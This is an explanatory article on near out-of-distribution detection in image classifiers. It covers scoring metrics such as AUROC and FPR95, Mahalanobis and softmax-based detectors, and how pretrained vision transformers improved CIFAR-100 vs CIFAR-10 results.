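# Large-scale pretraining and near out-of-distribution detection

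## What is near out-of-distribution detection, and how is it scored?

Near out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of a model's classes, in the hard case where its true class closely resembles some of them. Most image classifiers choose from a fixed list of classes. If the list is cat, dog and horse, the classifier sorts every picture into one of the three, so it will probably label a photograph of a wolf as a dog. A detector can also report that the picture shows something off the list. Researchers call the classes on the list in-distribution, or familiar, and an input from any other class an outlier, or out-of-distribution. For this classifier, a photograph of a wolf is a near outlier and a photograph of a house number is a far one.

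Near outliers matter because they are common in practice. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that looks for disease in medical images. The system will often encounter patients with atypical combinations of conditions, but will rarely receive an image from a completely broken sensor. In both cases it should refer the image to a human expert instead of guessing.

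In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) formally define the task as separating inputs that belong to K familiar classes from outliers, which belong to other classes. In the standard version, the developer trains only on the familiar classes and has no examples of outliers. The detector gives each input x a score S(x), which should be high for familiar inputs and low for outliers. It accepts x if S(x) is at least a threshold λ and flags it otherwise. In *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) choose λ so that the detector accepts a high fraction of familiar inputs, such as 95%. This method requires no outliers, which is useful because a developer usually cannot say in advance what the outliers will be.

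### Near and far outliers

Much of the research uses three public collections of small images. CIFAR-100 has 100 everyday classes, including mammals, fish, flowers, household devices and vehicles. CIFAR-10 has ten: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. SVHN consists of house numbers cropped from street-view photographs. When CIFAR-100 supplies the familiar classes, CIFAR-10 images are near outliers and SVHN images are far ones. Winkens and colleagues note that the two CIFAR collections share no classes, so in principle every CIFAR-10 image is an outlier. But some classes are similar, and a detector has to separate CIFAR-100's buses and pickup trucks from CIFAR-10's automobiles and trucks at a resolution of 32 by 32 pixels. The test sets also contain some labelling errors.

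The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) classifies outliers as near if they differ from the familiar data only in meaning, and as far if they also differ obviously in visual style. When CIFAR-100 is the familiar data, it counts CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet as near, and textures, handwritten digits and house numbers as far. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), notes that most outlier collections in earlier research were far ones, so the literature had put less weight on the harder problem of detecting near outliers. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) uses essentially the same division.

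Nearness is a matter of degree, and Winkens and colleagues propose a way to measure it. They train five classifiers on the familiar and outlier classes together, with correct labels for both. Then they show the classifiers new outlier images and record how much probability they wrongly assign to the familiar classes. The logarithm of the average is the confusion log probability. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset, leopards score −1.93 and oak trees −5.34. If the logarithm is natural, the classifiers assign about 15% of their probability to CIFAR-10 classes for leopards and about 0.5% for oak trees. This makes sense, since CIFAR-10 has cats and dogs but no plants.

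The measure also shows that it matters which collection is familiar. When CIFAR-100 is the familiar collection, all ten CIFAR-10 classes fall between −4.5 and −2.6. When CIFAR-10 is the familiar collection, the CIFAR-100 classes range from −7.4 to −0.8, so some are near and others are far. Papers usually write the familiar collection first, so "CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10" is the consistently near test, and "CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100" is generally easier.

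Detection is usually scored by AUROC, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Around 2020, scores were much lower for near out-of-distribution data than for far. Fort and colleagues put the best published result at about 85% for CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 (near), while several methods came close to 99% for CIFAR-100 vs SVHN (far). Pretrained vision models raised the near score to about 96% in 2021.

### AUROC and FPR95

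Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because it depends on the threshold and on the mix of inputs. If 990 of 1,000 inputs are familiar, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate but detects no outliers. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) therefore used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones as the threshold changes. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen outlier.

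For example, suppose a detector gives three familiar images the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three outliers the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each familiar image with each outlier makes nine pairs. The familiar images at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than all three outliers, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than the outliers at 0.3 and 0.2. The familiar image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 89%.

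AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change it. Swapping which group is the "positive" one doesn't change it either, provided the scores also change sign. But AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use, and it ignores how rare outliers are. Performance at a working threshold is commonly measured with FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, where lower is better.

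Papers define FPR95 in two ways, depending on which group they treat as positive. Fort and colleagues treat outliers as positive because they want to detect them. Their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of outliers. Ming and colleagues treat familiar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to keep 95% of familiar inputs.

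In the example above, with only three images per group, 95% means all three. Catching every outlier requires flagging everything up to 0.7, which wrongly flags the familiar image at 0.4, so Fort and colleagues' version gives one in three, or 33%. Keeping every familiar image requires a threshold of 0.4, which lets in the outlier at 0.7, so Ming and colleagues' version also gives 33%. The two versions agree here only by coincidence. If the weakest familiar image scored 0.1 instead of 0.4, the first would stay at 33% and the second would jump to 100%, because a threshold low enough to keep that image admits every outlier. Readers therefore need to know which group a paper holds at 95% to interpret its FPR95 figure.

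A detector's FPR95 can look much worse than its AUROC. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested a standard detector with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN, a set of house-number images, as the outliers. Its AUROC was 89.88%, but at the threshold that kept 95% of the familiar images, it rejected only 32.47% of the outliers, which is an FPR95 of 67.53%. The same detector still has trouble with near outliers when it runs on an ordinary classifier. *RankOOD* (2025) lists it at 80.27% AUROC and 54.80% FPR95 with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data.

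### Two detection scores

The standard detector in those comparisons is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, its logits z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one, and the score is simply the largest:

p(k | x) = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

MSP(x) = maxₖ p(k | x)

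With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of about 0.94. With logits of 2, 1.5 and 1, it gets about 0.51. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 would flag the second input as out-of-distribution.

MSP can work even when the probabilities themselves are misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. The AUROC for separating digits from noise was still 90%, because real digits mostly scored even higher. The probabilities can mislead because softmax compares the listed classes only with one another and doesn't measure how well the input matches any of them in absolute terms. A wolf looks much more like a dog than like a cat or a horse, so "dog" can get nearly all the probability.

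Lee and colleagues' alternative measures how far an input lies from the familiar data. It works on the embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents an image, usually read just before the final layer. Write f(x) for the embedding of x. The method runs the training images through the network, averages the embeddings of each class k to get a class centre μₖ, and computes one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that describes how embeddings spread around their centres. (Σ is the name of the matrix here and not a summation sign.) In the form that Fort and colleagues use, the score is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre:

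Maha(x) = −minₖ ½ (f(x) − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μₖ)

Lee and colleagues leave out the ½, which has no effect on the order of the scores and so none on AUROC.

The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes this different from ordinary distance. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, and a class is centred at (0, 0). The two numbers vary independently among its members, with variance 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the centre, but the squared Mahalanobis distance is 2²/4 = 1 for (2, 0) and 2²/0.25 = 16 for (0, 2). Their scores are therefore −0.5 and −8. A sensible threshold would flag (0, 2), because members of the class almost never lie that far from the centre in the second number, whereas (2, 0) is an ordinary member.

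Lee and colleagues give a theoretical reason for sharing one covariance matrix across classes. If each class formed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with the same spread, the class probabilities would take exactly the softmax form, so the embeddings of a softmax classifier may fit this assumption. Sharing the matrix also gives a steadier estimate because it uses images from every class. CIFAR-100, for example, has 50,000 training images but only 500 per class.

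On the far test of CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Lee and colleagues raised AUROC from 89.88% with MSP to 93.92% with the basic Mahalanobis score. Adding a small adjustment to each input and a weighted combination of scores from several layers brought it to 99.14%. On the near test of CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Winkens and colleagues found the Mahalanobis method almost no better than MSP (77.5% vs 77.1%), while their own method reached 78.3%. In the same comparison, a method that uses statistics called Gram matrices from several layers tied for the best result on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN (99.5%) but came last on the near test (67.9%).

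Winkens and colleagues attribute poor near out-of-distribution detection more to the embedding than to the scoring formula. A network trained only to separate its training classes need not represent anything else. In their toy problem, one coordinate is enough to tell two classes apart, and the outliers differ in the other. Ordinary training discards the second coordinate, so no score computed afterwards can recover it. The obvious remedy is a richer embedding, which large-scale pretraining can provide.

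### Pretrained models and how to use them

Pretraining means training a model on a large general dataset before applying it to a particular task. One of the two kinds of pretrained image model that matter most here is the vision transformer (ViT), introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts a picture into square patches, so a 224 by 224 pixel picture becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector (768 numbers in the "Base" size), and the model adds information about the patch's position. It also adds one extra vector, the class token, to the sequence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base model. In each layer, an operation called attention combines information across the vectors using learned weights, and a small network then processes each vector separately. The final state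 of the class token serves as the embedding of the whole picture. Because this design has few built-in assumptions about images, it needs a lot of training data. When trained on ImageNet, with 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes, ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks, an older type. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, with 14 million pictures in 21,000 classes, or on a Google collection of 303 million, they matched or beat the best convolutional networks.

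*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which learns from captions instead of a fixed set of labels. CLIP has two networks, one that embeds images and one that embeds text, trained together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For each batch of 32,768 pairs, the model computes the cosine similarity between every image and every text, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Of the more than one billion combinations, only 32,768 are real pairs. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of all the others. Afterwards, a picture of a dog and the phrase "a photo of a dog" should have similar embeddings, so CLIP can classify pictures using only the class names.

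Developers apply a pretrained model to a new task in three main ways. Fine-tuning replaces the last layer with a new one, sized for the task's classes, and then trains all the parameters. Linear probing trains only the new last layer, which for CIFAR-100 on a ViT-Base has about 77,000 of the model's 86 million parameters. With frozen features, the developer leaves the model unchanged and computes a score directly from its embeddings. For example, *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes one fixed vector per input from models such as DINOv3 and applies a version of the Mahalanobis distance that needs no class labels. MSP in its original form can't be used with frozen features, because it needs a last layer trained on the task's classes.

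Linear probing and fine-tuning each have drawbacks. Radford and colleagues prefer linear probes for judging a pretrained model, because fine-tuning can repair, and so hide, what pretraining failed to learn. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that fine-tuning is more accurate than linear probing on data like the training data, but can be less accurate on shifted data when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. "Out-of-Distribution" in their title refers to a classifier's accuracy on shifted data, not to detecting inputs that belong to none of its classes.

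### Two senses of "familiar"

A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 has seen only the classes in its task, but a pretrained network may also have seen classes outside it. Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's training data by searching for 500,000 queries, which included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. "Dog" and "truck" are easily common enough to qualify. So when CIFAR-10's dogs serve as outliers for a CIFAR-100 task, CLIP has almost certainly trained on many pictures captioned as dogs. They still count as outliers because "dog" is not one of the task's classes.

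Researchers have settled on defining familiar classes by the list of class names the user supplies. Ming and colleagues define these classes by the task at hand "instead of the classes used in pre-training". Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, describe this as a significant change from the older idea of an outlier as an input unlike the training data. For CLIP-based detection, they say, an outlier is any input that matches none of the supplied class names. The same picture can therefore be familiar for one user and an outlier for another, even with the same model, and either user can change how it is classified by editing their list.

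This definition is reasonable for someone who wants to sort pictures into a given set of classes and set the rest aside. It is less helpful to someone who wants protection against things the model has never encountered, which was much of the original motivation. A detector that picks out CIFAR-10's dogs may do so because pretraining taught the model what dogs look like, which doesn't guarantee that it would flag an object absent from the pretraining data. The usual precaution against contaminated tests is to remove duplicates of the test images from the pretraining data, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues did. This keeps the model from training on the test images, but it doesn't solve the problem because all other pictures of dogs remain in the pretraining data.

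## How much did pretrained transformers improve near-outlier detection?

In 2021, Fort and colleagues raised detection performance on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 from about 85% to 96% by fine-tuning a pretrained vision transformer and scoring its embeddings with the Mahalanobis distance. This was the founding result for pretrained detectors, but it has since been surpassed. The same approach gave a much smaller gain on DNA sequences.

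### Earlier attempts

Before 2021, it wasn't clear that pretraining helped with near outliers. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) pretrained a convolutional network on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. Using MSP, it reached a mean AUROC of 83.1% across eight sets of outliers, compared with 69.4% for the same kind of network trained from scratch. But about 86% of that gain came from two sets of random noise, on which the network trained from scratch scored around 50%. With CIFAR-10 as the outliers, the AUROC was 75.5% without pretraining and 75.3% with it. Pretraining did help on the easier reverse task, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, where it raised the AUROC from 87.1% to 90.7%.

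A year later, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, found a more consistent gain in text. They trained classifiers to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then tested them on text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts and image captions. Older kinds of language model averaged between 49% and 73% AUROC. BERT, a transformer pretrained to fill in missing words, averaged 88.1%, and a larger version averaged 88.4%, so size made little difference. The amount of pretraining text can't fully explain the gain either, because BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas some weaker models used word embeddings learned from about 840 billion. Most of these outliers were far ones, such as newsgroup posts about motorcycles, which have little in common with film reviews.

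Winkens and colleagues tried to get a richer embedding without any outside data. Their contrastive training makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It trains the network to give the two copies similar embeddings and different pictures different embeddings, even when the pictures belong to the same class. This pushes the network to represent more about each picture than its class. They combined it with label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence and so keeps each class in a tighter cluster. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 63.9%, contrastive training alone 72.1%, label smoothing alone 74.1%, and both together 78.3%, just ahead of earlier methods.

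Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) set the 85% record in *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition*. Their system has a network that embeds the picture, a classifier that uses the embedding, and a density model that estimates how probable the embedding is under the familiar data. It flags a picture if the estimated probability is too low. They trained all three parts together so that the embedding would suit both classification and density estimation. With no pretraining on outside data, the system scored 85.6% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 and 95.1% with the datasets swapped.

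### The 2021 result

Fort and colleagues mainly used two models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a ViT-Base and a hybrid in which a convolutional network processes the picture before the transformer does. They fine-tuned all of each model to classify CIFAR-100, leaving out data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) because they got better embeddings without it. They scored each test picture with the Mahalanobis distance and, for comparison, with MSP. They used no outliers in fine-tuning, although ImageNet-21k contains the kinds of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10.

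The hybrid model scored 96.23% with the Mahalanobis distance. It wrongly ranked an outlier above a familiar picture in about 4% of pairs, compared with about 14% for the previous record-holder. MSP on the same model scored 92.08%, which also beat the old record. Since MSP is the simplest score available, this suggests that most of the improvement came from the model rather than the scoring formula. A larger ViT scored 97.98%, and an ensemble of ViTs scored 98.11%. In the reverse direction, the hybrid scored 98.52%.

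The detectors make more errors than these scores suggest. To catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, the hybrid wrongly flagged 18.73% of the CIFAR-100 pictures with the Mahalanobis distance and 37.73% with MSP. When CIFAR-100 pictures were the outliers, catching 95% of them with the Mahalanobis distance meant wrongly flagging 6.89% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

The gap in scores between near and far outliers almost closed. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, the hybrid scored 96.23% on near outliers from CIFAR-10, 97.80% on house numbers and 99.03% on textures. Its lowest score was 93.95%, on photographs of places, where Winkens and colleagues had reported about 82%.

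The gain was smaller on a task with larger images. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and used photographs of places as outliers. With MSP as the score, AUROC rose from 79% for an earlier convolutional network to 82.79% for the ViT. With the largest logit, it rose from 83% to 89.43%. The Mahalanobis distance gave 87.35%, less than the largest logit.

A separate group, Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, got nearly the same CIFAR results in *OODformer* (2021). They fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-Base, scored its embeddings with a Mahalanobis distance, and reported 96.1% on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 and 98.6% on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100.

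Some of the remaining errors came from flaws in the test data. Fort and colleagues examined the CIFAR-10 images that the model placed closest to the CIFAR-100 classes. The top two were a fox labelled as a cat and a kangaroo labelled as a deer. Both animals are CIFAR-100 classes, so the model was right to treat the images as in-distribution. The next closest were automobiles and trucks that looked like buses and streetcars. Many of CIFAR-10's automobiles are vans, and CIFAR-100's bus class also includes vans.

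### How do people do on the same task?

Fort and colleagues also estimated human performance by doing the task themselves. A program showed 20 pictures at a time, drawn at random from the two CIFAR test sets, and the person clicked on those from any of CIFAR-10's ten classes. They sorted 3,780 pictures over three sessions in April 2021, with an average AUROC of 95.90%. This is close to the hybrid's 96.23%, but the two numbers are hard to compare.

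One reason is that the human task was easier. The person had to remember only ten classes, so CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution dataset. The model scored 98.52% in that direction.

The other reason is that a click is a yes-or-no answer, while the model gives a graded score. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is the average of the share of CIFAR-10 pictures the person clicked and the share of CIFAR-100 pictures they didn't. A score of 95.90% therefore means an error rate of about 4%. A model with 96% AUROC makes more errors than that when it has to give yes-or-no answers. At the threshold where the hybrid caught 95% of the CIFAR-10 outliers, it accepted 81.27% of the CIFAR-100 pictures, for an average of about 88%. With the two datasets swapped, the same calculation gives about 94%. Other thresholds might do a little better, but on this measure the person did at least as well as the model.

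The human figure is also rough. It comes from researchers who knew the datasets well, and they didn't claim it was the best a person could do.

### Which part of the model made the difference?

To find out what caused the improvement, Fort and colleagues fine-tuned several other pretrained models on CIFAR-100 and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 images as outliers. The models included BiT (Big Transfer), a family of convolutional networks; MLP-Mixer, which splits an image into patches as a ViT does but combines them with fully connected layers instead of attention; and a ViT pretrained without labels using DINO.

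| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller | 87.01% | 81.71% | 81.15% |
| BiT, larger | 91.55% | 90.10% | 83.69% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.40% | 95.31% | 90.22% |
| ViT-Base | 90.95% | 95.53% | 91.89% |
| ViT-Base, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.71% | 93.05% | 88.82% |
| ViT-Base, pretrained with DINO | 88.95% | 88.78% | 81.25% |

The larger BiT model was slightly more accurate than ViT-Base on the familiar classes, but its AUROC was more than five points lower, so accuracy doesn't explain the differences in detection. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k wasn't enough by itself to beat the 85.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reached without outside data, since the smaller BiT model scored below that.

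Attention doesn't seem to be essential, since MLP-Mixer, which doesn't use it, did almost as well as ViT-Base. Koner and colleagues attribute the transformer's performance to its ability to combine information from across the whole image, which attention makes possible. That explanation could still be right, because MLP-Mixer also combines information from all the patches. Fort and colleagues conclude more cautiously that pretraining helps ViT and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT.

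These comparisons can't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of architecture because they don't include a ViT trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. Such a model would probably be a poor classifier, as ViTs need a lot of training data, so the test might not be very informative. The models also differ in size and training, so the gap between BiT and ViT-Base may not be due to architecture alone.

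The DINO comparison is better controlled. When fully fine-tuned, the ViT-Base pretrained with labels was more accurate than the DINO version, so Fort and colleagues stopped its fine-tuning early to make the two about equally accurate. It then scored 93.05% on outlier detection, and the DINO model scored 88.78%. Fort and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels, but the DINO model came from another research group with its own training method, so the labels may not be the only cause. The DINO model still beat the old record with the Mahalanobis score, but not with MSP.

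### Was fine-tuning necessary?

A follow-up by largely the same team, *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021), indicates that the large gain depended on fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance gave 67.19% with frozen features from a pretrained ViT-Base, below the 74.91% from a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-100. After fine-tuning, the ViT scored 94.42%.

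Ren and colleagues trace the problem to how the Mahalanobis distance adds up. The squared distance is a sum over all the directions in the embedding space, often hundreds of them. In their convolutional network, familiar pictures and outliers differed along only about 120 directions. The many others contributed about the same amount for both groups, and this drowned out the useful part. Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance:

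RMDₖ(x) = MDₖ(x) − MD₀(x)

Here MDₖ(x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to the centre of class k, and MD₀(x) is the squared distance from x to the centre of all the training data, using the spread of the whole set. The detector flags x if its smallest RMDₖ over the classes is too large. Along directions unrelated to class, the spread within a class is about the same as the overall spread, so the contributions to the two terms nearly cancel. What remains comes mostly from the directions that separate the classes.

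Using the relative distance instead of the ordinary one raised the frozen ViT's score from 67.19% to 79.91%, still slightly behind the convolutional network trained from scratch, which rose from 74.91% to 81.01%. The fine-tuned ViT's score fell slightly, from 94.42% to 93.09%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the directions that interfered with detection.

The ranking of architectures also seems to depend on fine-tuning. With frozen features on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues report an AUROC of 84.60% for the smaller BiT model and 79.91% for ViT-Base, using the relative distance. That comparison is doubtful because they list exactly the same BiT figures before and after fine-tuning, so one set is probably a copying error. The results for the reverse direction don't have this problem. The frozen models were almost level, at 89.87% for BiT and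 89.73% for ViT-Base, but after fine-tuning on the familiar classes, ViT-Base led by 98.82% to 94.94%.

### A few examples of the outliers

Sometimes a developer does have a few examples of likely outliers. A team building a high-stakes system might be willing to collect some, or might retrain the system regularly and add the outliers it has already caught. Fort and colleagues call this setting few-shot outlier exposure, and their method works as follows:

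1. Take the pretrained ViT, with or without fine-tuning on the familiar classes, and compute embeddings for the familiar training pictures and the few outlier pictures.
2. Train a small classifier on these embeddings, with one output for each familiar class and one for each outlier class. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar collection and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, it has 110 outputs.
3. During this training, repeat the outlier pictures until the classes are balanced. With one picture per CIFAR-10 class, each is repeated 500 times, to match the 500 pictures in each CIFAR-100 class.
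4. For a new picture, add up the probabilities of all the familiar classes and use the sum as the detection score.

Suppose the classifier gives a picture of a van a probability of 0.35 for bus, 0.25 for pickup truck and 0.05 for all the other familiar classes together. It gives the remaining 0.35 to two outlier classes, 0.30 to automobile and 0.05 to truck. The detection score is the total for the familiar classes, 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.65. MSP would give only 0.35, because it ignores the probability on every familiar class except bus.

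Very few examples were enough. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 for the hybrid model.

| Pictures per outlier class | Fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 first | Not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.70% | 88.73% |
| 2 | 99.02% | 92.94% |
| 3 | 99.16% | 93.25% |
| 10 | 99.46% | 95.73% |
| 100 | 99.67% | 97.70% |

Giving the detector one picture of each of the ten outlier classes cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 3.77% to 1.30%. Fine-tuning mattered here as well, since the model without it scored lower with ten pictures per class than the fine-tuned model had with none. Fort and colleagues also tried putting all the outliers into a single extra class, which a developer could do without knowing what the outliers are. This made little difference for the fine-tuned model. They also tested CLIP, giving the detector only the names of the outlier classes.

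The test outliers in the few-shot experiment came from the same ten classes as the examples, so the 99% scores measure how well the detector recognises kinds of outlier the developer has already identified. A detector trained with dogs and trucks as example outliers might do no better on other kinds of outlier than it did without the examples.

### Bacterial DNA

Fort and colleagues also tested pretraining on DNA sequences, using an existing benchmark that simulates the discovery of new bacteria. The familiar classes are ten kinds of bacteria discovered before 2011. Sixty kinds discovered between 2011 and 2016 serve as outliers for development, and another sixty discovered after 2016 are the outliers in the final test. The detector gets a sequence of 250 DNA letters and decides whether it comes from one of the ten familiar kinds. The problem is realistic because about 60–80% of the sequences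 in real samples can come from bacteria nobody has studied.

A small BERT-style transformer was pretrained to predict the 15% of letters hidden in each sequence. It got 48% of them right, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four letters. It was then fine-tuned to classify the ten familiar kinds. The earlier convolutional network had a best AUROC of 65.84%, using MSP. The fine-tuned transformer scored 73.53% with MSP and 77.49% with the Mahalanobis distance. With the Mahalanobis distance, catching 95% of the outliers still meant flagging 68% of the familiar sequences.

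The pretrained transformer also tended to detect bacteria more easily when they were genetically distant from all ten familiar kinds, as one would expect. With the convolutional network and the Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was unrelated to genetic distance across the sixty test classes. Few-shot exposure to one sequence from each outlier class raised AUROC to between 82% and 84%, and a hundred sequences from each raised it to about 88%.

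The development outliers contributed to this result. To improve performance, Fort and colleagues added the unlabelled development sequences to the pretraining data, including sequences from the sixty kinds discovered between 2011 and 2016. They also used the development outliers to choose which saved version of the model to test. The sixty kinds in the final test were different, so the test wasn't contaminated. But unlike the image detector, this one was built with access to outliers. Its pretraining data also came from the benchmark itself rather than from a large general collection.

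The choice of saved version mattered a great deal. Ren and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis AUROC peaked at 77.49% early in fine-tuning, when the model was still a mediocre classifier, and had fallen to 55.87% by the end. Without outliers to test on, a developer would have no obvious reason to stop at the peak. The other two scores held up better, with the transformer reaching 72.04% with the relative Mahalanobis distance and 72.02% with MSP at the end of fine-tuning. A convolutional network trained to the end scored 68.98% and 66.53%, respectively. On these figures, pretraining and the change of architecture together added about 3 to 5.5 points, compared with the nearly 12 that the original comparison suggested.

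## Why does pretraining help, and does the gain grow with model size?

Pretraining probably helps because it makes a network represent features that the task's own classes don't require, and near outliers often differ from the familiar classes only in such features. Larger pretrained models also tend to detect near outliers better. The evidence on size is more limited, because the main study tested only three sizes each of one image model and one language model, and the largest wasn't always the best.

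### How a new class lands on an old one

Training does not push a classifier to represent more than it needs to tell its classes apart, as Winkens and colleagues' toy problem illustrates. Fort and colleagues call this shortcut learning and suggest that large-scale pretraining makes classifiers less prone to it.

Suppose a network only has to tell turtles from sunflowers. Turtles are mostly green and sunflowers are yellow, so it can separate them by one number, greenness, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose also that turtles average 0.9 and sunflowers 0.1, and that each class has a variance of 0.01. If the network receives a picture of a green car with a greenness of 0.88, the car's squared Mahalanobis distance from the turtle centre is (0.88 − 0.9)²/0.01 = 0.04. The average for turtles is 1, so the car is closer to the turtle centre than most turtles are.

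Suppose the network also represents boxiness. Turtles and sunflowers both average 0.1 on it, again with a variance of 0.01, and the car scores 0.9. The car's squared distance from the turtle centre becomes 0.04 + (0.9 − 0.1)²/0.01 = 64.04, so any sensible threshold flags it. Boxiness doesn't help to tell turtles from sunflowers, so training on those two classes doesn't push the network to represent it. Pretraining on the 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21k does, because those classes include many kinds of vehicle.

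Having the feature isn't enough if the detection score doesn't use it. MSP would still miss the car, because boxiness adds 64 to its squared distances from both the turtles and the sunflowers, and a classifier that compares the two distances would still give "turtle" nearly all the probability. The relative Mahalanobis distance would miss it too, because the 64 appears in both of its terms and cancels, so the car gets exactly the same score as a turtle of the same greenness.

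Fort and colleagues plotted embeddings of turtles, sunflowers and automobiles, with automobiles as the outliers. In a small convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-100, the clusters overlapped and the automobiles lay close to the familiar classes. A pretrained ViT that hadn't been fine-tuned separated the three classes well, but its Mahalanobis scores didn't identify the automobiles as outliers. After fine-tuning, the clusters were distinct and the automobiles had high Mahalanobis distances. This fits the account above that detection needs both the right features and a score that uses them.

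The two-class example exaggerates the problem. CIFAR-100 includes buses and pickup trucks, so a network trained on it has to learn something about vehicles. Feature loss is a matter of degree, and pretraining may help for other reasons.

### Do better classifiers detect outliers better?

The simplest alternative is that pretraining makes classifiers more accurate, and more accurate classifiers are better at detecting outliers. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) trained a small convolutional network on some of the classes in each of several standard datasets and used the remaining classes as outliers. With CIFAR-10, for example, six classes were familiar and four were outliers. Across datasets and training methods, accuracy on the familiar classes had a correlation of 0.95 with AUROC.

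Some of that correlation probably comes from differences between the datasets, since handwritten digits are easier than photographs for both classification and detection. But Vaze and colleagues also tested many architectures on a single task, using the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes as the familiar ones. They built a hard set of 1,000 outlier classes that resemble the familiar classes and an easy set of 1,000 that don't. The correlation was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy one. Within the ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, the correlation was 0.99 or higher on both sets.

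Vaze and colleagues base their explanation on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. With unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest for a perfectly calibrated classifier, so they expect more accurate models to be better calibrated, and low confidence to be a better sign of a new class. A weakness of this argument is that calibration only concerns familiar inputs. The turtle and sunflower classifier could be perfectly calibrated on those two classes and still be almost certain that a green car is a turtle.

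The link is still useful in practice. Vaze and colleagues improved a plain classifier with longer training, stronger data augmentation and label smoothing, and used its largest logit as the detection score. The classifier beat the best specialised methods on four of six standard benchmarks.

The ViT was an exception to the trend, as it was for Fort and colleagues. Vaze and colleagues point out that their ViT's pretraining data included the outlier classes.

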